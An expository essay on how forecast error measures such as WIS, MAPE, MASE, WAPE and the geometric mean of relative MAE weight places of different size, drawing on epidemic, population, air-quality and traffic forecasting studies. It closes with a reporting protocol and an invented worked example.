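During the pandemic, the COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected forecasts of deaths and hospitalizations for the United States and for each state. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used them for its forecasting web page. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain how the Hub would score them. Each team reported 23 quantiles of its predicted distribution. The weighted interval score (WIS) compares all of them with the true value $y$:

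$$\text{WIS}=\frac{1}{23}\sum_{k=1}^{23}2\,\big(\mathbf{1}(y\le q_k)-\tau_k\big)(q_k-y)$$

Here $q_k$ is the quantile for probability $\tau_k$, and $\mathbf{1}(y\le q_k)$ is 1 if the true value $y$ is at or below $q_k$ and 0 otherwise. If a team gives the same number for all 23 quantiles, the WIS equals the absolute error. The Hub scored point forecasts by absolute error, so the WIS and the absolute error are both in deaths and weight the states similarly.

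Bracher and colleagues acknowledge that large states and weeks with many deaths dominate these averages, and consider this appropriate. They argue that forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur should be penalized more than forecasting 2 when 4 occur, but MAPE treats both as 50% errors. They also object that the optimal forecast for MAPE is neither the mean nor the median of the predictive distribution.

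The argument is convincing if the purpose is to measure total harm and each missed death matters equally. It doesn't cover fairness between places, since one state with 400 deaths a week can outweigh a hundred states with 4. Absolute error also treats overpredicting by 200 deaths the same as underpredicting by 200, although a shortage of hospital beds is probably worse than a surplus. Bracher and colleagues accept that the best score depends on the consequences of different errors, and suggest studying what public health officials prefer.

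Lauer, Brown and Reich (2020), in *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health*, had recommended scores that do not depend on scale, although Reich is a co-author of both papers. They reason that case numbers near a seasonal peak are larger, more variable and harder to forecast than those in quiet months, so even a good forecaster makes larger errors near the peak. They suggest using logarithms or the relative MAE, which divides a forecaster's MAE by that of a reference model on the same series. A relative MAE of 0.9 means that the forecaster's average error is 10% smaller than the reference model's.

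Relative MAE weights places differently from plain MAE only if the scorer computes the ratio separately for each place. Suppose the reference forecaster has an MAE of 100 in a city and 2 in a village. Forecaster A has MAEs of 90 and 3, and forecaster B has 95 and 1. Dividing each forecaster's summed errors by the reference's gives 0.91 for A and 0.94 for B, so A ranks first, as it does on plain MAE. Computing the ratio for each place and then averaging gives 1.2 for A and 0.73 for B, so B ranks first.

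A reference forecast also shows whether a large error reflects a poor model or a hard task. *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data* compares several models on weekly counts of influenza-like illness in Switzerland. One of them, hhh4, had an RMSE of 1,769 cases for forecasts one week ahead, about a third of the 5,010 for a naive forecast based on the same week in earlier years. For forecasts covering 30 weeks, its RMSE was 8,749, about a third higher than the naive forecast's 6,527.

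### Scoring after a log transformation

Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, take the logarithm of both the forecasts and the true values before computing the score. They recommend using the log scores in addition to the usual ones.

They first argue that epidemics grow exponentially, at least early on. Suppose a region has 100 cases a week and the true growth rate is 0.2 per week. After four weeks it has $100\,e^{0.8}$, or 223 cases. A forecaster who assumes a rate of 0.1 predicts 149, and one who assumes 0.3 predicts 332. Both get the growth rate wrong by 0.1, but their absolute errors are 73 and 109 cases. On the log scale both errors are 0.4, the error in the growth rate times the four weeks, and they would be the same in a region that started with 100,000 cases.

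The median is still the optimal point forecast for absolute error on the log scale. This error is close to a percentage error when forecasts are close to the truth, but it does not favor low forecasts as MAPE does. However, in a simulation by Bosse and colleagues, taking logarithms of the finished scores instead of the data favored overconfident models.

The table applies several measures to the two misses in Bracher and colleagues' example. The last column shows how many times as much the large state's miss counts as the other miss.

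| Measure | 200 forecast, 400 occur | 2 forecast, 4 occur | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 40,000 | 4 | 10,000 |
| Absolute error | 200 | 2 | 100 |
| Absolute error of square roots | 5.86 | 0.586 | 10 |
| Absolute error of log(x + 10) | 0.669 | 0.154 | 4.3 |
| Absolute error of log(x + 1) | 0.691 | 0.511 | 1.4 |
| Absolute percentage error | 50% | 50% | 1 |

Bosse and colleagues tested the log transformation on the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected weekly forecasts of cases and deaths one to four weeks ahead. They computed the WIS for seven models across 32 locations and 92 weeks between March 2021 and December 2022, once on the raw counts and once on log(x + 1).

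For a single location and week, the seven models mostly kept their order, but averaging over many forecasts changed the rankings considerably. The two sets of scores agreed less for forecasts further ahead. The Hub's ensemble, which combines the submitted forecasts, remained the best under both. The ILM-EKF model's relative score for cases improved on the log scale because its large overshoots counted for less.

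Differences in size between countries only partly explain the changes in ranking. The rankings also changed when Bosse and colleagues looked at each location separately, because case numbers within a country rise and fall by large factors. In Germany, forecasts that missed the downturn after the peak of May 2022 contributed a lot to the raw scores and less to the log scores. Forecasts that missed the upswing of July 2021, when numbers were still low, barely affected the raw scores but did badly on the log scale. A health ministry that wants early warning of a new wave would care more about missed upswings.

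### How much small places count on the log scale

Bosse and colleagues' other main argument is that if the standard deviation of the outcome grows in proportion to its mean, a perfect forecaster gets about the same expected score on the log scale at every size. If counts follow a Poisson distribution, this holds on the square-root scale instead.

They tested which case fits the Hub's forecasts better by estimating how the WIS grows with the predicted median. An exponent of 1 would favour the logarithm, and an exponent of 0.5 would favour the square root. The estimated exponents were between 0.83 and 0.89. For case forecasts two weeks ahead, the exponent of 0.877 implies that the raw score is about 3,200 times as high when the median is 100,000 as when it is 10. On the log scale, the score for the smaller target is about twice that for the larger one. The log transformation makes scores much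 more comparable, but gives small places slightly more weight than large ones.

The exponent also implies that relative error falls by only about a quarter for each tenfold increase in size. It would fall by about two thirds if counting noise were the only source of error. Most of the error in these forecasts must therefore come from something else, such as misjudged growth rates.

Zero has no logarithm, so Bosse and colleagues add a constant to every forecast and true value before taking logs. They used 1, partly by convention. The constant has little effect on values more than five times as large, but it largely determines how much the smallest places count. Suppose one forecast predicts 5 cases where none occur, and another predicts half the true number in a large country, an error of about 0.69 on the log scale. The first error counts 12 times as much as the second with a constant of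 0.001, 2.6 times as much with 1, and only 0.6 times as much with 10.

The effect on the Hub data was similar. With a constant of 0.001, the smallest locations received the most weight. With a constant ten times the median observed value, the weights were almost the same as with no transformation. Bosse and colleagues recommend plotting each location's average score for several constants and choosing one that gives the desired weights. This choice is as much about policy as statistics, and it works best if the scorer makes it before seeing the rankings.

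Zeros in the forecast cause a second problem. A predicted range of 0 to 20 deaths for a small country is narrow in deaths but extremely wide on the log scale, and the WIS penalizes wide ranges. Bosse and colleagues suggest adding a larger constant, such as 10, in such cases.

### Four measures at once in EpiCastBench

A benchmark can also report several measures and leave the choice to the reader. *EpiCastBench* (Panja, Li and colleagues, May 2026) compares 15 models on 40 datasets covering eight diseases, including COVID-19, dengue and measles. Each dataset has 4 to 107 series, mostly one per province or state. It computes MASE, sMAPE, MAE and RMSE for each series and then averages each measure over the series, so the scores are averages over places.

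The best model often depends on the error measure. For eight of thirteen of the COVID-19 datasets, from Australia to Ireland, the model with the lowest MASE for short-term forecasts is not the one with the lowest RMSE. In five of those eight, the two models are the pretrained Chronos-2 and TimesFM, whose scores are nearly equal. The difference is clearer in the Colombian data, where Chronos-2 has a lower MASE than KAN, a small neural network (3.70 against 4.10), but a higher RMSE (65.8 against 64.2).

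MASE is also unstable when many places report almost no cases. On daily COVID-19 cases in Canada, the N-BEATS network has a much better RMSE than the LSTM network (174 against 415), but its MASE is 1,112, about 150 times LSTM's 7.3. MASE divides a forecast's average error by the average absolute day-to-day change in the series' history. In a province with a single case in 313 days, that average change is 2/312, or 0.0064, so a forecast that is wrong by one case a day has a MASE of 156. A few provinces like this could produce the whole difference in MASE, in which case the smallest places dominate the score.

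Panja and colleagues leave out MASE for the longer Canadian and Chilean forecasts and sMAPE for one dengue dataset, because zeros made the values unstable. They compare the models overall by mean rank, so N-BEATS's MASE of 1,112 counts the same as any other last place. On short-term MASE, Chronos-2 has an average rank of 2.04 and TimesFM 2.43, well ahead of KAN at 5.66. This is strong evidence that the two pretrained models usually do well, but weaker evidence for a ministry choosing a model for one country. Close results are also less certain because they used a single random seed.

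### Population counts

A place's population is rarely zero, so MAPE is much more stable for population forecasts than for epidemic forecasts. But across all the places in a country, MAPE still mostly reflects errors in villages, because they usually outnumber cities, while RMSE mostly reflects errors in cities.

Derval, Docquier and Schaus (2019), in *An aggregate learning approach for interpretable semi-supervised population prediction and disaggregation*, encountered this problem when estimating where people in Cambodia currently live, rather than forecasting future population. Their model spreads census counts over a map of 100-metre cells, using data such as night-time light, roads and hospitals. They trained it on some districts and tested it on the communes of others. Earlier work had mostly used RMSE, but they object that it overweights densely populated communes, which are more numerous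 and already show fairly precisely where people live.

Their alternative, the per-pixel error (PPE), weights the absolute percentage error of each commune $u$ by its area:

$$\text{PPE}=\frac{\sum_u \text{area}_u\,\dfrac{|\text{prediction}_u-\text{census}_u|}{\text{census}_u}}{\sum_u \text{area}_u}$$

In an example by Derval and colleagues, two sets of estimates both have an RMSE of 700, but one has a PPE of 86.5% and the other 10%. The next table compares their own model, trained to minimize PPE, with a random forest (a standard machine learning method) scaled to correct its tendency to predict too many people. They scored each method before and after adjusting its estimates to match the known total of each district.

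| Method | PPE before | RMSE before | PPE after | RMSE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on PPE | 45.4% | 6,202 | 39.8% | 4,408 |
| Scaled random forest | 127.5% | 4,742 | 39.7% | 3,200 |

Before the adjustment, PPE and RMSE rank the methods in opposite order, by wide margins. This is partly because the model was trained on PPE, but another version trained on RMSE also beat the random forest on PPE. After the adjustment, the methods are practically tied on PPE, and the model trained on PPE is significantly worse on RMSE. The district totals provide much of the information that had separated the methods.

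Adjusting estimates to a known total does not always improve them. If two communes have 100 people each and the predictions are 120 and 40, scaling them to the true total of 200 gives 150 and 50. If the communes are equal in area, the PPE rises from 40% to 50%.

PPE suits someone who needs a map that is accurate for most of the land, but it is a poor guide to total harm. If a rural commune of 5,000 people covers a hundred times the area of a town of 50,000, a miss of 5,000 people counts a thousand times as much in the commune as in the town. A government distributing vaccines would care about the 5,000 people equally in both places. PPE also divides by the true count, so, like MAPE, it favours low estimates.

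### Clean air and busy airspace

*Interpretable PM2.5 Forecasting for Urban Air Quality* (Gondal, Ul Qudous and colleagues, 2026) forecasts hourly concentrations of fine particles in Beijing. It leaves out MAPE and sMAPE because concentrations near zero make them unstable. The test readings range from 0 to 1,408 micrograms per cubic metre, and the best of the three models refitted each week is off by about 30 on average.

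The Beijing forecasts cover only one location, so the near-zero values occur at different times. MAE and RMSE work well here because they need not adjust for differences in size between places, and hours with clean air distort them little. Comparing Beijing with a cleaner city would again require a relative measure.

*Unlocking air traffic flow prediction through microscopic aircraft-state modeling* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) forecasts how many aircraft will appear in two zones around an airport in the next 15 minutes. The approach zone near the ground averages about 12 aircraft, and the control region above it averages about 34. The paper reports WAPE alongside MAE and RMSE so that readers can compare the zones fairly. The table shows three of the methods tested. The naive forecast repeats the last count, AeroSense is the paper's own model, and the additive model predicts separately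 whether each aircraft will appear and then adds up the results.

| Method | Approach zone, MAE | Approach zone, WAPE | Control region, MAE | Control region, WAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive forecast | 2.45 | 20.4% | 4.23 | 12.6% |
| Additive model | 3.22 | 26.9% | 3.19 | 9.5% |
| AeroSense | 1.31 | 10.9% | 1.45 | 4.3% |

Within a zone, WAPE ranks the methods in the same order as MAE, so it matters only for comparisons between zones. AeroSense's MAE is lower in the approach zone than in the control region, but its WAPE is lower in the control region.

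Neither MAE nor WAPE alone shows how hard a zone is to forecast. The additive model has almost the same MAE in both zones, yet it is 31% worse than the naive forecast in the approach zone and 25% better in the control region. AeroSense's MAE is 0.53 times the naive forecast's in the approach zone and 0.34 times in the control region. AeroSense therefore also does better in the control region on this ratio, but by a smaller margin than on WAPE, which is 2.5 times as high in the approach zone.

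A naive forecast is a better yardstick here than a theoretical minimum based on Poisson noise, because it reflects how predictable the real traffic is. Many of the aircraft that will appear in the next 15 minutes are already in the air, so their number is much more predictable than a Poisson count. The Poisson minimum is therefore too high. For a mean of 12, it would be an MAE of 2.7, twice that of AeroSense.

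### What operational evaluations can show

Teams submitted their forecasts to the Forecast Hubs before anyone knew the outcomes, so the Hubs provide evidence that most benchmarks cannot. Gondal and colleagues gave their models the actual future concentrations of four gases, which would be unavailable in real use, and they say that the models' operational skill remains untested. Panja and colleagues and Wang and colleagues also tested their models on past data.

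Cleaning real data involves choices that affect scores. Bosse and colleagues removed about 13% of the weekly observations per location because they were negative or the Hub had marked them as anomalies. They also removed a few erroneous forecasts, fewer than 0.2% for each model, because these influenced the averages too much. They say that a regular evaluation should normally keep such forecasts, since a user would have received them.

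Teams also skip weeks and places, and a team that submits only for countries that are easy to forecast would have a good average score. To correct for missing forecasts, Bosse and colleagues compared each pair of models only on the forecasts both had made, dividing one model's score by the other's. A model's relative skill is the geometric mean of its ratios. Large countries still dominate each ratio when the scores are computed on raw counts.

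Forecasting many places does not necessarily provide much independent evidence, because a new variant can surprise forecasters in 32 countries in the same month. A small difference in average score may therefore be due to chance, even across thousands of forecasts. Bracher and colleagues note that the usual test for comparing two forecasters, the Diebold–Mariano test, has no widely accepted extension for forecasts that are related across locations.

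Recorded outcomes are also imperfect. Lauer and colleagues point out that disease surveillance usually captures only a fraction of cases and that health agencies often revise their figures later. Forecasts can also change what happens. If a forecast of 400 deaths leads a state to close schools and the state then records 200, the forecaster gets an absolute error of 200, the same as one who misjudged the epidemic. Lauer and colleagues suggest forecasting several scenarios with different interventions, which would let a scorer compare the outcome with the forecast for the policy the state chose.

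## Reporting a comparison across datasets of different spatial size

When a road agency compares two forecasters on a city network and a rural one, the city dominates RMSE, and MAPE breaks down on nearly empty roads. The main alternatives divide errors by a quantity that increases with the size of the place, rather than by individual true values.

### WAPE

WAPE is the MAE divided by the mean of the true values:

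$$\text{WAPE} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}|y_i-\hat{y}_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i} = \frac{\text{MAE}}{\bar{y}}$$

The mean $\bar{y}$ is the same for all forecasters scored on the same observations, so within one dataset WAPE always ranks them as MAE does. In the three-place example, the true values add up to 1,110 and the absolute errors of P, Q and R add up to 63, 54 and 62.5. Their WAPEs are 5.7%, 4.9% and 5.6%, so Q ranks first, as it does on MAE.

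Average MAE and average WAPE over several datasets can rank forecasters differently, because WAPE divides each dataset's MAE by its own mean $\bar{y}$. Suppose the mean flow is 400 vehicles on a city network and 20 on a rural one. Forecaster A has an MAE of 40 on the city network and 4 on the rural network, and forecaster B has 44 and 2. A has the lower average MAE (22 against 23), but B has the lower average WAPE (10.5% against 15%). The four Californian highway networks have mean flows between 237 and 277, so the two averages would rarely rank forecasters differently there.

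WAPE doesn't stop large places from dominating within a dataset. Computing WAPE for each place and then averaging prevents this, but a place's WAPE is undefined if its true values are all zero and unstable if it has only a few events. Hewamalage and colleagues also advise against WAPE for series with trends or sudden changes of level, because a single mean poorly represents the size of such series.

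### MASE and RMSSE

For place $i$, the divisor in MASE is $a_i$, the average error of a naive forecast over the $T$ observations before the test period:

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\text{MAE}_i}{a_i}, \qquad a_i=\frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T}|y_{i,t}-y_{i,t-m}|$$

With $m=1$ the naive forecast repeats the last value, and with $m=24$ on hourly data it repeats the value from the same hour of the previous day. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* explains that the divisor comes from the history because dividing by the naive forecast's error in the test period requires several forecasts for each series, which are not available when each series has only one at a given horizon.

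A model can have a MASE above 1 and still be more accurate than the naive forecast at the same horizon. The divisor is the average error of naive forecasts made one step (or one season) ahead, while the model may be forecasting twelve steps ahead, which is harder.

The choice of $m$ can change which forecaster ranks first. Suppose forecaster A has an MAE of 30 on a motorway and 8 on a rural road, and forecaster B has 36 and 7. On the motorway, repeating the last hour has an MAE of 120, and repeating the same hour of the day before has an MAE of 40. On the rural road, both have an MAE of 10. With $m=1$, the average MASE over the two roads is 0.525 for A and 0.500 for B, so B ranks first. With $m=24$, A ranks first, with 0.775 against 0.800. Anyone who reports MASE should therefore report $m$ as well.

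RMSSE does the same with squared errors. For $h$ test observations at place $i$,

$$\text{RMSSE}_i=\sqrt{\frac{\frac{1}{h}\sum_{t=T+1}^{T+h}(y_{i,t}-\hat{y}_{i,t})^2}{\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}(y_{i,t}-y_{i,t-1})^2}}$$

and the overall score is an average over places. Because MASE rewards the median and RMSSE the mean, RMSSE is the safer of the two where most values are zero.

Both measures assume the history is a fair guide to the size of the errors. If the history is almost constant, the divisor is close to zero, as with the Canadian provinces that pushed one model's MASE above 1,000. If a new bridge triples the traffic on a road just before the test period, the errors triple while the divisor stays the same, and that road can dominate the average.

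A single unusual day has the opposite effect. Suppose a road's daily count usually changes by 10 vehicles, but a festival once brought 1,000 extra vehicles for one day of the past year. Two of the 365 changes are about 1,000, which raises the divisor in MASE from 10 to 15.4 and the divisor in RMSSE from 10 to about 75. The road's RMSSE falls to roughly a seventh of its former value, so the road has little effect on the average across roads.

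### The geometric mean of relative MAE

Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, compute the relative MAE for each place and average these ratios with a geometric mean:

$$\text{AvgRelMAE}=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{N} r_i^{\,n_i}\right)^{1/\sum n_i}, \qquad r_i=\frac{\text{MAE}_i}{\text{MAE}_i^{\text{ref}}}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of forecasts at place $i$.

They object to MASE because it takes an arithmetic mean of ratios. If a model halves the naive forecast's error at one place and doubles it at another, the ratios are 0.5 and 2. Their arithmetic mean is 1.25, so the model seems worse than the naive forecast, while their geometric mean is 1. The choice of mean is partly a judgement, since someone who thinks that doubling an error does more harm than halving it does good may prefer the arithmetic mean.

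The geometric mean has a clearer advantage when the choice of reference is arbitrary. Taking logarithms gives

$$\ln \text{AvgRelMAE}=\frac{\sum_i n_i\ln \text{MAE}_i}{\sum_i n_i}-\frac{\sum_i n_i\ln \text{MAE}_i^{\text{ref}}}{\sum_i n_i}$$

The second term is the same for every forecaster, so a different reference multiplies all the scores by the same number and leaves the ranking alone. The three-place example shows this:

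| Geometric mean | P | Q | R | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative to P | 1 | 0.42 | 0.28 | R |
| Relative to Q | 2.38 | 1 | 0.67 | R |

An arithmetic mean of error ratios can rank two forecasters differently depending on which one is the reference. In the large and small places alone, P misses by 30 and 3, and Q by 50 and 2. With P as the reference, Q's ratios are 1.67 and 0.67, which average 1.17, so P looks better. With Q as the reference, P's ratios are 0.6 and 1.5, which average 1.05, so Q looks better. The geometric mean favours P by about 5% either way.

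Davydenko and Fildes tested the measures on monthly demand for 412 household and personal care products. Experts at the manufacturer had adjusted 4,779 of the 6,882 statistical forecasts, and the question was whether the adjustments helped.

| Measure | Statistical forecast | Adjusted forecast | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPE | 47.9% | 56.9% | Statistical |
| Median absolute percentage error | 25.0% | 20.0% | Adjusted |
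| MAE divided by mean demand, averaged over products | 0.36 | 0.37 | Statistical |
| MASE | 0.96 | 0.90 | Adjusted |
| Geometric mean of relative MAE | 1.00 | 0.90 | Adjusted |

MAPE rose particularly sharply for upward adjustments, from 38.9% to 61.5%, although the experts had lowered the MAE by 4% on average. Raising a forecast helped most in months when demand turned out high and did most harm when it turned out low, and MAPE gives the low months the most weight.

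The geometric mean fails when any MAE is zero, because the whole product becomes zero. Places with very small errors also influence it strongly. If R had missed by 0.005 instead of 0.5 at the small place, an improvement of only about half a unit, its score relative to P would have fallen from 0.28 to 0.06.

It also needs several forecasts per place. With one forecast per place, as in the three-place example, it averages the logarithms of single errors and favors forecasters who are often almost exactly right, even if they sometimes miss badly. Davydenko and Fildes (2016), in *Forecast Error Measures*, compare two forecasters with the same RMSE, one of whom has more very small and more very large errors. That forecaster scores 0.69 relative to the other but has an MAE only about 20% lower, so the geometric mean overstates the advantage. Davydenko and Fildes find that this bias is usually negligible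 with more than five forecasts per series.

*EnergyBench* (2026), a live benchmark of day-ahead forecasts for European electricity markets, averages errors over days before dividing by the reference forecast's average error. If it divided day by day, one calm day on which the reference was nearly right could dominate the score. The researchers also warn that their reference, which repeats the previous week, is weak for wind and solar power, so ratios well below 1 are unremarkable there.

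### Averaging across datasets

Any average over datasets depends on a choice of weights, even when the weights are equal. EnergyBench gives every series the same weight, and the researchers explain that its standings therefore describe performance across forecasting problems, which may differ from performance on the series that account for most of the energy.

Weighting datasets equally can have unintended effects when they overlap. The Californian highway network of 8,600 sensors includes all the sensors of the San Diego, Bay Area and Los Angeles networks. If a researcher averages the MAE over all four networks, each San Diego sensor counts once among 716 and again among 8,600, so it gets 13 times the weight of a sensor outside the three regions. Averaging over the three regions and a fourth group of the remaining 1,698 sensors would at least count every sensor only once.

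Averaging in stages can prevent such imbalances. *OpenMHC* (2026), a benchmark for models of data from wearable devices, averages first over the channels in each category and then over the categories, so a category with many channels doesn't outweigh the others. A spatial benchmark could do the same with sensors, regions and kinds of data.

Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) compare models on *fev-bench*, a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks. They divide each model's error on each task by the error of a seasonal naive forecast, then take the geometric mean of these ratios across tasks. They limit each ratio to between 0.01 and 100 so that no single task decides the result. Using a different forecast as the reference would not change the ranking unless a ratio reached one of these limits.

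They also report win rates, the chance that a model beats a randomly chosen rival on a randomly chosen task. Both win rates and mean ranks can change when someone adds a model to the comparison. Suppose A beats B on two of three datasets. Their mean ranks are 1.33 and 1.67, so A leads. Now two more models join that are slightly worse than B everywhere but better than A on the third dataset. A's ranks become 1, 1 and 4, with a mean of 2, while B's mean stays at 1.67, so B now leads.

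### Testing a difference

A traffic benchmark can contain hundreds of millions of errors, but nearby sensors see the same weather, holidays and accidents. Suppose the difference between two forecasters' errors has the same variance at each of $N$ places, and a correlation of $\rho$ between any two places. At any one time, the $N$ places then carry as much information as

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

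independent places. For 3,000 sensors and a correlation of only 0.05, this is about 20.

The Diebold–Mariano test checks whether the average difference between two forecasters' errors is larger than chance would explain. Treating every sensor and hour as independent would make tiny differences look certain. A simple alternative is to average the difference over all places in each hour, which leaves one time series. Differences shared across places then make that series vary more, and the test can allow for the correlation from one hour to the next.

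A bootstrap can also give a confidence interval for the difference. The scorer draws whole weeks at random from the test period, with replacement, keeping all places in a week together, and recomputes the difference. After a thousand repeats, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The Californian benchmark tests on only a fifth of a year, about ten weeks, so even this interval would be rough, however many sensors the benchmark has.

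Baygin and colleagues show how much the unit of resampling matters, using a classifier that was 85.7% accurate on 700 recordings from ten people. Treating the recordings as independent gave an interval from 82.9% to 88.1%, while resampling whole people gave one from 67.7% to 91.6%, more than four times as wide. The OpenMHC benchmark also resamples whole participants because data from the same person on different days may be correlated.

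The choice of unit to resample also determines what the interval measures. Resampling weeks shows whether a model would probably win again on the same roads in other weeks. Shchur and colleagues resample the tasks instead, which shows whether the result depends on the mix of datasets. Resampling tasks works with 100 tasks, but not with four road networks, three of which are parts of the fourth.

Davydenko and Fildes use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which does not require normally distributed data, to test whether the logarithms of the relative MAEs differ from zero. The test assumes that the series are independent, which is more plausible for sales of shampoo and soap than for traffic on neighbouring roads.

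With eleven rivals, the simplest correction for multiple testing lowers the significance threshold for each comparison from 5% to about 0.45%. Hewamalage and colleagues describe tests that compare a whole group of methods at once, such as the Friedman test, which uses mean ranks. They note that with very many series even tiny differences become significant, and that adding poor methods to the group can hide a real difference between the good ones.

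*Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* (2026) recommends reporting confidence intervals for relative scores, which researchers rarely do. If the interval runs from 1% to 9% improvement, the difference is probably real but may be too small to matter.

### One measure or several

Forecasting researchers disagree about whether a comparison should use a single measure. Gneiting advises fixing the measure or the target in advance, because one that doesn't match the task can lead to "grossly misguided inferences". In *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?*, Kolassa concludes from this that a forecaster judged by several measures should usually submit a different number for each.

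Fixing the measure in advance also prevents researchers from picking a favourable one afterwards. If a new model and its rival were equally good and the three measures were unrelated, the new model would win on at least one of them 87.5% of the time. RMSE, MAE and MAPE are related, so the true figure is lower, but the traffic papers that headline different measures show that researchers are tempted to choose a favourable one.

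Researchers who prefer several measures point out that one forecast often has many users. *Forecasting and loss functions* argued in 1988 that this makes it impractical to match the training loss to the measure, and that there was little evidence that matching would change the outcome of comparisons. Hewamalage and colleagues treat extra measures as a sanity check. They cite an exponential smoothing method that gave better forecasts when fitted to a mixture of MAPE, RMSE and MAE, even when the forecasts were scored on a single measure. They also cite *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures*, which found that a mismatch between loss and measure hardly affected accuracy.

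That last study used average ranks, however, so it gives little evidence about scores pooled over places of different size. Measures that agree closely overall can also disagree about which methods are best. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested methods for predicting the course of AI training runs. Three alternative measures ranked the methods almost as MAE did, with average rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.97, but all four measures gave the same top three methods in only three of ten groups of runs. Relative error at the end of the run agreed much less with MAE, with a correlation of 0.24 in a group where several runs ended near zero.

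Gneiting's objection applies to measures with different targets, not to different weightings of the same target. Given enough forecasts per place, pooled MAE and the geometric mean of relative MAE both reward forecasting the median, but pooled MAE reflects the busiest roads and the geometric mean reflects the typical road. RMSE and RMSSE both reward forecasting the mean and differ in a similar way. Forecasters who predict a whole distribution can submit its median for the MAE pair and its mean for the RMSE pair.

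An organization with one known use for its forecasts should therefore choose one measure in advance. A public benchmark has no single user, so it can reasonably report both pairs if it names the main one beforehand. MAPE adds little to these unless every true value is far from zero.

### A reporting protocol

The order of these steps matters, because the early ones are choices that a researcher could otherwise adjust after seeing the results.

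1. State what the forecasts are for and whether that use needs the mean or the median. An operator who adds up forecasts over places needs means. A planner for whom one vehicle too many costs as much as one too few needs medians. Baygin and colleagues suggest RMSE where large errors are costly, MAE for the typical error in units, and a percentage measure only where true values are far from zero.

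2. Train every model on a loss that matches the target, or take the matching number from its predicted distribution. If a rival's published version used another loss, retrain it or say that the comparison favours the new model.

3. Decide how to treat zeros and missing readings. Real zeros belong in the score, and missing readings don't. Report the share of data dropped for small and large places separately, and name the software library if it puts a floor under the divisor.

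4. Give the results for each dataset and each size of place before any average. Group the places by their size in the training period, so that surprises in the test period can't move a place from one group to another. It also helps to publish a file with each place's number of scored observations, mean, MAE and RMSE. For all of California this would have 8,600 rows per model, and any reader could compute the pooled scores, the WAPE or a geometric mean from it.

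5. State the averaging rule in words, including the weights of places and of datasets.

6. Include a naive forecast that suits the data. Hewamalage and colleagues found that Autoformer, a neural network, had a published MAE of 0.941 on exchange rates 720 days ahead, while repeating the last value gave 0.694. A later network, FiLM, had beaten that forecast in its paper, but none of their five attempts to reproduce the result did. Seasonal data need a seasonal reference. On electricity transformer temperatures, the network Informer had an MAE of 0.435 against 0.766 for a classical model without seasons. A similar classical model with daily and yearly seasons reached 0.297.

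7. Keep the same competitors on every dataset. If a model runs out of memory on the largest network, leave it out of the average, or follow Shchur and colleagues and give it the seasonal naive forecast's error there.

8. Report a confidence interval for each important difference, with the unit of resampling and the number of training runs.

9. Say where the measures disagree, in the summary as well as in the tables.

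### A completed example

The report below compares two models on a city with 200 roads and a region with 1,000. The figures are invented, and for simplicity all roads in a group are alike. The first table lists the choices.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Use and target | Planning roadside staff; too many and too few vehicles cost the same, so the median |
| Main measure | MAE, chosen before scoring |
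| Training loss | Absolute error for both models |
| Zeros and gaps | Real zeros count. Missing readings dropped: 2% in the city; in the region, 7% on quiet roads and 1% on busy ones |
| Averaging | MAE for each road, then the plain mean over roads. For relative MAE, the geometric mean over roads, then over the two datasets |
| Naive forecast | The same hour one week earlier |
| Competitors | The same on both datasets, with three training runs per model |
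| Intervals | 95%, from resampling the 26 test weeks with all roads kept together |

The second table gives the results, with lower scores better. Quiet roads carry 20 vehicles an hour on average and busy roads 500.

| Places and measure | Naive | Model A | Model B | A minus B (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City, 100 quiet roads, MAE | 8.0 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 0.8 (0.4 to 1.2) |
| City, 100 busy roads, MAE | 100 | 60 | 66 | −6.0 (−9.2 to −2.9) |
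| City, all roads, MAE | 54.0 | 33.0 | 35.6 | −2.6 (−4.3 to −0.9) |
| Region, 900 quiet roads, MAE | 8.0 | 6.4 | 5.2 | 1.2 (0.9 to 1.5) |
| Region, 100 busy roads, MAE | 110 | 66 | 72 | −6.0 (−9.5 to −2.4) |
| Region, all roads, MAE | 18.2 | 12.4 | 11.9 | 0.5 (−0.1 to 1.1) |
| Both datasets, relative MAE | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.07 (0.04 to 0.10) |

In both datasets, model A is better on busy roads and model B is better on quiet roads. The overall MAE favours A in the city, where half the roads are busy, and slightly favours B in the region, where nine in ten are quiet. Relative MAE favours B because it gives each road in a dataset the same weight.

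A researcher who had developed model B could truthfully write that it lowers relative MAE by 10% compared with A. A fair summary would also include the result on the main measure:

> Model A has the lower MAE in the city (33.0 against 35.6 vehicles an hour), and the two models are too close to separate in the region. Model B has the lower relative MAE across the city and the region. The rankings differ because A forecasts busy roads better, while B is better on quiet roads.
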